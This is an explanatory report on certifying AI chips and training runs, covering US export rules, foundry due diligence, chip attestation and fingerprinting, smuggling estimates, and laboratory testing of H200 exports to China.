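# Certifying AI chips, computing clusters and training runs by inspection and registration before use

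## What is certified, and why AI hardware can be inspected

Certifying AI hardware is a way to govern artificial intelligence through the machines it runs on. An authorised body checks a chip, computing cluster or planned training run against stated requirements, and the owner may ship the chip, switch on the cluster or start the run only if the check succeeds. The United States already requires licences for many exports of the most powerful AI chips, but most of the other steps exist only in bills before Congress or in research papers.

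An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. Buyers usually receive it inside a server. A cluster is many accelerators connected by links fast enough for them to work on one job. A training run is one continuous effort to produce a model. Engineers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses (floating-point operations, or FLOP).

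Registration means entering a chip, computing cluster or training run in an official record before a set event, such as a sale or first use. Inspection means checking the physical thing, or its papers, against what someone declared. A certificate is an authorised body's statement that the thing meets the requirements. Provenance is the documented history of who designed, made, packaged, sold, moved and held a chip. A complete registration can still be false, so a certificate based only on registration is no more reliable than the person who filled in the form.

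Chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models, which are all easy to copy. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI pointed out that chipmaking needs physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable", and a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk built on that remark to propose a registry of chip owners. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why computing power suits regulation: outsiders can detect large training runs because the buildings they need draw a great deal of electricity, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and the number of operations is a rough measure of what the resulting model can do.

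Ansari points out a weakness in each reason. A power meter cannot distinguish a training run from a climate simulation. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so what that number indicates changes over time. Control over buyers depends on chipmaking staying concentrated among a few producers, and Ansari expects that concentration to last only about as long as engineers would need to build the stronger checks.

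### From design file to data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States and sends each design as a file to a foundry, the factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. For chips of this class, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. This is the narrowest point on a chip's path from designer to user. Asterisk counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world that could make advanced AI chips. An inspector at the foundry could record how many wafers it started, for which design and for which customer. The foundry knows who sent the file, but not always whom that customer works for. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that TSMC was under investigation over chips it had made for the Chinese firm Huawei.

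The wafer then goes to a packager, which cuts it up, mounts the working pieces together with memory, and tests the result. Inspectors can now count finished chips and record a number for each. Scrap matters here too, because a chip recorded as defective is easy to divert. United States export rules already presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved status is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the foundry or packager shows otherwise. A rule of November 2026 narrowed the ways of doing so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

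Next, a server maker installs the accelerator in a server with several others. The maker can record which chips went into which server, which is useful because an inspector who reads only the outside of the server sees the server's serial number, not the chips'.

The server may then pass through a distributor and a reseller. According to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), each of these transactions is an opportunity for smuggling, and manufacture outside the United States makes it harder for American law enforcement to notice or step in (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). A notice of each sale would be the natural record, and CNAS proposed that exporters and owners notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs United States export controls, of every export, re-export and change of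 ownership. Customs papers alone are a poor substitute, since Chinese sellers have told reporters of shipments relabelled as tea or toys.

Once a server is installed in a data centre, it stays in one place, draws power and joins a network, so an inspector can visit it and a distant computer can exchange signals with it. Such visits already happen for commercial reasons. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, cites press reports about a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require a site visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to confirm the installation.

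Chip companies once had employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes that practice as expensive and open to abuse. The practice also seems unlikely to work for millions of individual chips.

### Five claims a certificate may make

A certificate for an accelerator can assert any of five things, and each needs its own evidence.

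- Which device this is. A printed serial number is weak evidence. A message signed with a secret key inside the chip, called an attestation, is stronger.
- Where it was made. The evidence lies in the foundry's and packager's records.
- What it can do. A laboratory can measure this, and a 2026 United States rule requires such tests for some chips bound for China, part of the policy on selling Nvidia's H200 there that Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, criticise.
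- Who holds it, and where. Sales records bear on this, as do site visits and timed signals that bound the chip's distance from a trusted server.
- What the holder uses it for. This takes records of the computing itself, or at least of the customers who pay for it.

Proving one claim does not prove the next. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, cited an investigation by the news outlet The Information into smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached the copies to other machines. An inspector who finds the right number in the right building has therefore not established which server is there or where the original went.

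Where chips are and who owns them are also separate questions. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia hardware for data centres in South-East Asia. Epoch AI quotes reporting that it imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's processors, while Nvidia's own count across the company's sites came to about 86,000. That leaves the location of roughly 50,000 processors in question. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) reports separate doubts about whether the company is a front for the Chinese government, which even a perfect count of its servers would not settle.

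A chip can stay with its approved owner in its approved location and still serve a customer that export rules are meant to exclude. For example, a company in China can rent computing time on chips in Malaysia. BIS addressed this in the November 2026 rule, which requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in United States export rules, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Checking the chips' location could not detect a breach of this licence requirement.

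*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) makes a similar division, treating location, user and use as separate problems with separate tools. Background checks on a buyer work before the sale but do not help with monitoring afterwards, and timed signals reveal little until a chip is running. Finding a chip in Jakarta is evidence of smuggling only if someone knows it should be in Singapore, so CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a single body know the intended location of each chip, however often it changes hands.

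### Who may be lying

How much of this an authority needs depends on what the certificate is for, and above all on whom it has reason to distrust.

Export controls are meant to keep chips with permitted holders in permitted places. Buyers, brokers and shell companies have a motive to lie, and sometimes the seller's own staff do too. United States prosecutors have indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of diverted servers. Most of the evidence is abroad, where BIS has few people and limited powers. CNAS put the likely profit from three reported smuggling cases at about $140 million, compared with a budget of roughly $55 million a year for BIS's export enforcement.

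Under domestic safety rules, a regulator usually knows, or can find out, where a company's chips are, but it cannot easily see how much computing went into a model or whether the developer took the precautions it promised. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 United States executive order imposed reporting duties on developers and cloud providers until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on companies' own figures, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain. A dishonest developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that none sees the total, but the developer's staff, accounts and electricity bills would still be within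 reach of a court.

International agreements are much harder to verify, because the party under suspicion may be a government. It controls the territory and the police, can order its companies to falsify their books, and may have its own foundries making unregistered chips. Inspectors would need some assurance that no undeclared chips exist, as well as checks on the declared ones. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature, including meters inside the chip that count operations and cryptographic proofs of what a training run did. It cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. It also argues for the modest standard of tamper evidence, which nuclear inspectors rely on, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with.

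Avellar hopes that export enforcement will serve as a trial for treaty verification. That seems right for site visits and location checks. It is less convincing for undeclared chips, because an exporter starts with a list of what it sold and a treaty inspector may not have one.

### How many chips go astray

The main practical reason governments want these checks now is diversion, the sending of a chip to a place or user other than the declared one. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nobody has a good count of how many chips are diverted.

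AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate for the number of physical chips is about 466,000.

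Epoch AI estimated this in two ways. The first starts from public allegations of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scales them up to account for cases nobody noticed. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese grey-market sellers by a guess at how much each one sells, which gives 700,000.

The first route depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI puts that share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% that relies on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the tally by 10% and 80% gives 2.8 million and 350,000, before any discount for allegations that prove false. That discount could be large, because two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the tally. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that servers worth $510 million reached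 China. There were no public charges or court filings over Megaspeed as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Other estimates look similar but are not independent. CNAS had a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The ChinaTalk figure starts from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI's grey-market model also draws on CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide. This shouldn't cast doubt on whether large-scale smuggling happens, but it does mean that nobody could say with confidence whether a new inspection scheme had cut smuggling by half.

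### The law in December 2026

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) presented it as closing a way around the limits on physical shipments. The rule also added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had already declined to enforce.

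The main draft law is the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The options include on-site audits and timed location checks. An amendment that Representative Huizenga (2026) drafted in June refers to chips "illegally diverted or accessed", which seems to cover remote use as well as smuggling. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding chip measures to the annual defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Faisal lists the Chip Security Act among these measures, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither bill is law yet.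 Nvidia has said that it will make running its tracking software a condition of business for specialist cloud companies outside the United States, though this is not a legal duty.

The table lists the main measures for each step.

| Step | In force | Draft law | Proposal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of origin and identity | Presumption that advanced chips from unapproved designers are controlled | – | A provenance record for every chip |
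| Laboratory test | Some chips bound for China | – | Tests for other exports |
| Chip registry | – | Chip Security Act: location tracking or inventory monitoring abroad | A register of every owner and transfer |
| Receipts for registry entries | – | – | Signed proofs that outsiders can check |
| Site inspection | BIS end-use checks abroad | Chip Security Act: on-site audits as one option | Inspection before a cluster starts work |
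| Training-run registration | EU duties above 10^25 FLOP, on self-reported figures | – | Registration in advance, with independent checks |
| Outside depositories | – | – | Independent keepers of records and location servers |
| Auditors of chip exports | – | – | Accreditation by BIS |
| Certificate | Export licences | AI Overwatch Act: temporary ban, and 30 days for Congress to block other licences | Permission to run a cluster or start a training run |

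## Proving where a chip was made and which chip it is

Linking a chip to a true record of its origin requires evidence from both the factory and the chip. Factory records can show how many chips of a given design a foundry made for a given customer. They can't show that a particular chip is one of them, which requires a mark on the chip or a measurement of it. United States rules cover the factory evidence in detail but leave it to manufacturers to identify individual chips.

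### The order that prompted the foundry rule

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key piece of silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors, although United States rules had barred Huawei from such supplies since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, had ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products and passed them to Huawei. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) puts the total at millions of dies (a die is one chip cut from the wafer, before packaging) and mentions a potential penalty of $1 billion for TSMC.

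Foundries had poor means of spotting such an order. Since October 2023, BIS had told them to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the export limits. It adds that contracts may forbid a foundry to study its customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge even from the file. If another company packages the dies, it can combine several modest ones into one powerful product. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also describes foundries struggling to detect false claims about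 performance.

BIS therefore stopped relying on customers' claims about speed and chose two facts that factories can check. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the foundry and the packager can together work out how many transistors are in the finished package.

### Who has to prove that a chip is harmless

The January 2025 rule, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, is the source of the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator. It covers logic chips (those that compute rather than store) made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. These include a great many ordinary processors for phones and laptops, so the foundry or packager can overcome the presumption if any one of these holds:

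- The designer has approved or authorised status. BIS and other agencies drew up an initial list of 33 approved designers, Nvidia, AMD and Apple among them. An authorised designer has not been through that vetting. It is a company with headquarters in Taiwan or one of two groups of mostly allied countries, with no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, and it agrees to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS.
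- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and declares that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packagers does the packaging and makes the same declaration.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The rule calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the density of its manufacturing process, meaning the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, and adding up the results. If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion, which is under the limit, but a package with two of these dies counts as 50 billion and is over it. Nvidia's H100, for comparison, has 80 billion. Because the density is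 what the process can achieve, a customer can't lower the count by saying that its layout leaves a lot of empty space.

Sophgo would probably have failed every test. As a Chinese company, it could not have had approved or authorised status. The committee's letter describes the exports that supplied Huawei as unpackaged dies, so neither TSMC nor an approved packager could have vouched for them.

American rules apply to factories in Taiwan and South Korea because they cover chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this coverage worldwide for advanced computing chips.

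### What BIS learns from foundries

The foundry has to complete a questionnaire for each authorised designer, covering whether the company is genuine, whether it or any other party appears on a government screening list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer that seems to be overpaying. The foundry must investigate any worrying answer before going ahead. Every three months it also reports to BIS the designer's name and address, the products that count as controlled, and the quantity sold.

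These reports are the closest thing in United States law to an official provenance record for AI chips, but they cover only authorised designers, not approved ones such as Nvidia. The accelerators that smugglers most want can therefore leave the foundry without appearing in the reports, unless BIS uses its power to ask for more. Leaving out approved designers makes sense if the worry is another customer that lies to the foundry, as Sophgo did, but it does little to stop a reseller from diverting chips that were ordered honestly. The reports also give quantities by product, so they could not help an inspector identify a particular chip.

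Authorised status was meant to be temporary. It was originally due to end on 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off to 31 December. After that date, a company can hold the status for only 180 days while BIS considers its application for approval. BIS expected the extra months to produce about 20 more approved designers and require 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. That is trivial compared with the work of designing an advanced chip, and waiting for several agencies to decide is probably the larger burden.

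### The change of November 2026

For about eighteen months it was unclear whether foundries still had to follow the rule. The worldwide licence requirement behind the presumption first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House Select Committee on China believed that TSMC and other foundries had kept complying, but in August 2026 it warned BIS that a foundry might take the announcement as permission to stop, and asked for guidance or a new rule.

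BIS's November rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), kept the presumption about advanced logic chips and made it harder to overcome. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains how. A low transistor count no longer helps if the designer, or the headquarters of its ultimate parent, is in one of three country groups that include China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS will accept neither the foundry's declaration nor an approved packager's. Only the designer's own approved or authorised status still overcomes the presumption.

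The change is aimed at any Chinese-owned company that sets up in South-East Asia and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make its AI chips in pieces, each below the transistor limit, but it affects many other companies too. According to 이, the declarations mainly helped small and medium-sized designers without approved status, and six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, so there is concern in South Korea about lost business. Chinese designers are hit hardest because they can't obtain approved status. BIS considers companies with headquarters in embargoed countries too vulnerable to being pressured into giving foundries false information. By 이's account, a Chinese phone processor made in Taiwan would now count as a data-centre accelerator, however few transistors it had.

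The new test depends on ownership, which a foundry can't measure as it measures a die, so the foundry must again judge whether a customer is telling the truth about itself. A front company in an unlisted country could hide its Chinese parent and still rely on a low transistor count. It would have to keep each package under 30 billion transistors, so one lie would do less damage than in the Sophgo case.

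### From a batch to a single chip

Even if the foundry's papers are accurate, someone still has to read an identity from each finished chip and record it with the foundry, wafer batch and packager. The obvious time to do this is during the packager's final test, because each chip is powered on then anyway. No United States rule requires such a record. The number of chips involved would be manageable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips produced as of 2023.

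The record also has to account for the chips that fail. Suppose a foundry delivers 1,000 wafers with room for 60 chips on each. The packager must then account for 60,000 chips. If 40,000 work and it declares 39,000, it can sell 1,000 accelerators without recording them, and the only sign in its records is a yield of 65% instead of 67%. Yields vary by more than that for innocent reasons, so an inspector would need to see the scrap, or proof that it was destroyed.

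A manufacturer or regulator can identify a chip by a printed label, a serial number that software can read, a secret key inside the chip, or a measured physical fingerprint.

A label is useful in a warehouse, where the chips are boxed and switched off. But labels are easy to copy, and once a chip is inside a server, nobody can see its label without opening the machine.

A serial number stored in the chip is far more convenient, because an operator can query thousands of chips over the data centre's network in minutes and compare the answers with a purchase list. This catches honest mistakes, such as a server delivered to the wrong site. It is weak against a dishonest operator, because the number isn't secret and the inspector receives it through software that the operator controls. Even a computer with no accelerator could be set up to report any serial number the operator chose.

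### An attestation, step by step

A secret key solves the copying problem because the chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it. The secret key, also called the private key, is one of a pair of mathematically linked numbers. It stays inside the chip and produces signatures. Anyone may have the other number, the public key, and use it to check those signatures but not to make them. Before sale, the manufacturer issues a digital certificate for the chip, a signed file that links the public key to that particular device. This file only establishes identity and is separate from the certificate that permits a chip to ship or operate.

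1. The inspector's server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. A security processor in the chip computes a short digest of the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. It joins the digest to the random number and signs both with the private key.
3. The chip returns the signed message and its digital certificate.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the random number is the one it just sent. A recording of an earlier reply would fail here.
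5. The server checks the manufacturer's own signature on the digital certificate, then looks the chip up in the manufacturer's list to see that the certificate is still valid. A manufacturer can cancel a certificate if it learns that someone has stolen the key.
6. The server compares the firmware digest with the values that the manufacturer has published for approved versions.

In symbols, the server sends *n* and the chip returns the digest *m* and the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *n* and *m*). The server accepts only if Verify(public key, *n* and *m*, *s*) succeeds and the manufacturer vouches for the public key. Changing a single digit of *n* or *m* makes the signature invalid.

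A successful check proves that something with that chip's private key replied after the server sent its challenge. If the key has never left the chip, then the chip exists, works, and was running the reported firmware when it replied. This is much stronger evidence than a serial number.

The reply does not show who owns or uses the chip, or where the chip is, since other computers can relay the message. It is evidence of where the chip was made only if someone recorded the public key at the factory along with the chip's history. An inspector in a data centre must also make sure that the reply came from the machine in front of them, because smugglers have used relabelled dummy servers. A chip that gives no reply may be broken, switched off or in another country.

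The proof depends on the key staying in the chip. Someone with physical access may be able to extract it, so O'Gara and colleagues consider robust protection against tampering essential, possibly even against attackers with the resources of a state.

### Measuring the chip itself

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose doing without the stored key. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of accelerator.) No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, even if they share a design, and their small physical differences affect how each one behaves. A fingerprinting system measures this behaviour once, stores the result as a reference, and measures again later to check for a match. Temperature and age also affect a chip, so the match is never perfect, and the system needs a tolerance loose enough to accept genuine chips but tight enough to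 reject substitutes.

Tee and Happel built a proof of concept that re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though that was the best result and not necessarily typical. They describe the tests as "small-scale" in their abstract but don't give the sample size there. The size matters because a system that identifies 30 out of 30 chips correctly could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. With 300 out of 300, the rate could be 1%.

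How accurate fingerprinting needs to be depends on how it is used. Suppose two different chips match by accident once in a million comparisons. If an owner says a machine contains a particular chip, the inspector makes one comparison, and that error rate is excellent. Even an owner with 1,000 other chips to substitute would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one that passed. But if the inspector wants to know which of 100,000 registered chips an unlabelled chip is, a false match will occur about one time in ten. Checking the whole register for duplicates takes about five billion comparisons and would produce about 5,000 false alarms. A test on a few dozen GPUs can't establish error rates this low, so the work shows that fingerprinting is promising, but not yet that it could support a national register.

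Another difficulty with remote use is that the measurements reach the inspector through the owner's computers, and an owner who knows what the reference looks like has a reason to fake them. Inspectors can avoid most of this problem by bringing their own equipment, but this requires a visit.

### Cost, chips already sold, and trust in the manufacturer

The costs in the table are rough comparisons between the methods, not prices.

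| Method | Cost | Chips already sold | Trust in the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Almost nothing per chip, but reading it takes a visit | Yes, though a label added later is no evidence of origin | Little; the main risk is copying by others |
| Serial number read by software | Almost nothing per reading | Yes, if the chip has one | Moderate: the manufacturer must give each chip a different number; the inspector must also trust the operator's software |
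| Secret key and attestation | Little extra circuitry; secure design, key handling at the factory and years of running a certificate service | Only models built with a key | Heavy: the manufacturer vouches for every key |
| Physical fingerprint | A reference measurement of every chip, and repeat measurements later | In principle yes, but only from the day of the first measurement | Little, if someone else takes the reference measurement |

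The circuitry for cryptography is tiny. Ansari describes a proposed security block that could check a signed operating licence using fewer than 40,000 of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Protecting the key is the expensive part, first in the factory and then for years while the chip belongs to an owner who may want to extract it.

For chips already in use, age is a bigger obstacle than cost. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators have had attestation keys since the H100 generation, so a regulator could start checking H100s and later models without new hardware. A manufacturer can't add a factory key to an older chip after selling it. It could send the owner a key as a file, but the owner could copy it. Fingerprinting could in principle cover older chips, but only from the first measurement onward. If an inspector takes a chip's fingerprint in Singapore in 2027 and finds the same fingerprint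 there in 2028, the chip has probably not been swapped for another, but neither measurement shows how it got to Singapore.

Attestation depends on trusting one company, the chip's manufacturer, which issues the digital certificates, keeps the list of valid ones and approves firmware versions. A dishonest employee with enough access could certify a device under a false identity or leave a batch of chips off the list. This is probably acceptable for United States export controls, because Nvidia is an American company and investigators can demand its records. It would be much harder to accept in a treaty, where Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia about American chips and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei about Chinese ones.

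One partial answer is to publish the design of the security processor. One of the hardware proposals that Ansari reviews recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs that anybody can examine for flaws or hidden features. Examining a design doesn't prove that the factory built it faithfully, so inspectors would still have to take some finished chips apart. The chip can also generate its own private key, so that the manufacturer never has a copy. The other side could then station a witness at the packager's final test to record each chip's public key. The manufacturer could not secretly add chips to that list or remove them, but the witness would know nothing about chips that went through a different factory.

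## Testing chips in a laboratory before shipment

An attestation can identify a chip but can't show whether it performs as its seller claims, which a laboratory can measure. The United States made laboratory testing a condition of some exports in January 2026, when it reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, lets the agency consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions, including the test. An exporter that won't commit to the test can still apply, but it faces the presumption of denial that BIS applied before the rule, which means it should expect a refusal.

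### Which chips qualify

A chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, which for the H200 is about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters because a chip running a large model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

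The rule gives AMD's MI325X as its other example. By AMD's published figures, that chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above those figures. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped to China directly from Taiwan and to chips shipped to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. The combined TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau also may not exceed half the TPP of the same product that the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would therefore have a quota of zero.

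### What the laboratory has to confirm

The laboratory must confirm that four figures are at or below those in the licence application:

- the TPP
- the total memory bandwidth
- the interconnect bandwidth, which is how fast the chip exchanges data with everything outside its package and affects how well it works in a cluster
- the amount of memory inside the package.

The exporter must also state the chip's peak power consumption and explain any change in its specifications since launch. The second requirement would help against a seller who sold a better chip under an old name.

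BIS's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the test as verifying "performance and security". The rule mentions only technical capabilities and functions, so a laboratory could apparently issue a valid certificate without looking for security flaws.

A speed test alone cannot establish that a chip's performance is "at or below" the rule's limit, because the chip may be capable of more than it does in the test. A measured TPP of 14,000 could come from an H200, which, like every chip, falls short of its theoretical peak in practice. It could also come from a much faster chip whose firmware limits its speed until it reaches the customer. To rule this out, the laboratory would also have to examine the hardware, including the size of the die, the number of memory stacks, and whether any disabled circuits are permanently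 disabled. This is fairly easy for the H200, because it has been on sale for a long time and there are plenty of known examples to compare it with. It would be much harder for a new design. Under the rule, the laboratory chooses the method.

### Who chooses the laboratory, and what BIS receives

The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, which raises the same doubts as any audit paid for by the company under audit. BIS sets criteria that the laboratory must meet but does not approve laboratories in advance. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, must do the testing in United States customs territory, and must have the expertise to check the figures. It may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its fee.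 This criterion does not cover an exporter's stake in the laboratory, but BIS describes the laboratories as independent organisations, which ought to exclude an exporter's own subsidiary.

The procedure has five steps.

1. The exporter applies through BIS's online filing system. It gives the chip's performance figures and confirms that a qualified laboratory will review every shipment.
2. BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant the licence.
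3. The laboratory tests the chips in the United States.
4. The laboratory gives the exporter a certificate confirming that the application described the chips accurately.
5. The exporter sends this certificate to BIS before the chips leave the country. BIS must also have the laboratory's name and address by then.

The weak point is that BIS receives the certificate through the exporter. The rule doesn't require a laboratory to tell BIS about a failed test, so an exporter with a bad result could try another laboratory. Requiring laboratories to send every result directly to BIS would fix this at almost no cost. The rule also doesn't require the certificate to list the serial numbers of the tested chips, or require anyone to seal the shipment after testing, so someone could swap chips between the laboratory and the airport without contradicting the paperwork.

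BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, by a letter to an exporter or a notice on its website. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses access to the easier review until it tells BIS that it has chosen another laboratory. The threat is serious because a laboratory could lose all its work of this kind in a day. But BIS would first need grounds for suspicion, and the rule does not provide for a second laboratory to repeat any of the tests. BIS promises only to check exporters' statements routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule also does not cover chips that a disqualified laboratory has already passed.

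### Testing in practice

For months there were no H200 shipments to China to test. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported testimony from late February that none had been sold. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first sizeable deliveries came to light in August, when the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

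The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which insisted on approving every purchase. In its report for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, Nvidia said that it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed, and that these sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Its November forecast still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

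The same quarterly report describes an inspection in the United States as a condition of Nvidia's H200 licences, so the condition was still in force that summer and the chips that reached ByteDance and Tencent should have been inspected. There appears to be no public record of which laboratory did the work, how many chips it tested or what it found, so outsiders can't judge how well the requirement works. Kessler told the committee that Congress had a list of the licence applications and their status, but the list is confidential.

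The main purpose of the laboratory test may have been to collect a tariff rather than to check the H200's speed. The chips come from Taiwan and incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for testing. President Trump had allowed the sales on the understanding that the Treasury would receive a 25% share, and Tang and Tran describe the detour through an American laboratory as a way of making the tariff apply. This seems right, because a qualified laboratory could have taken the same measurements in Taiwan, and nobody seriously doubted what an H200 could do. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

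### How many chips to test

In its explanation of the rule, BIS lets the laboratory choose a representative sample to test instead of testing every chip. BIS does not specify a sample size or how confident the laboratory should be in the result. The laboratory can work out both from the number of wrongly described chips it wants to be able to detect.

Suppose that a share *f* of the chips in a shipment are misdescribed, for example because they are faster than the application states. If the laboratory picks one chip at random, the chance that it is as described is 1 − *f*. If it picks *n* chips, and the chance is the same each time, the chance that all of them are as described is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one misdescribed chip is whatever remains:

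P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Rearranging this gives the number of tests needed for a chosen P:

*n* = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − *f*)

For a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of chips, a laboratory needs to test ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) chips, or 299 after rounding up. The formula does not include the size of the shipment, so the laboratory needs about 300 tests whether the shipment contains 30,000 chips or a million.

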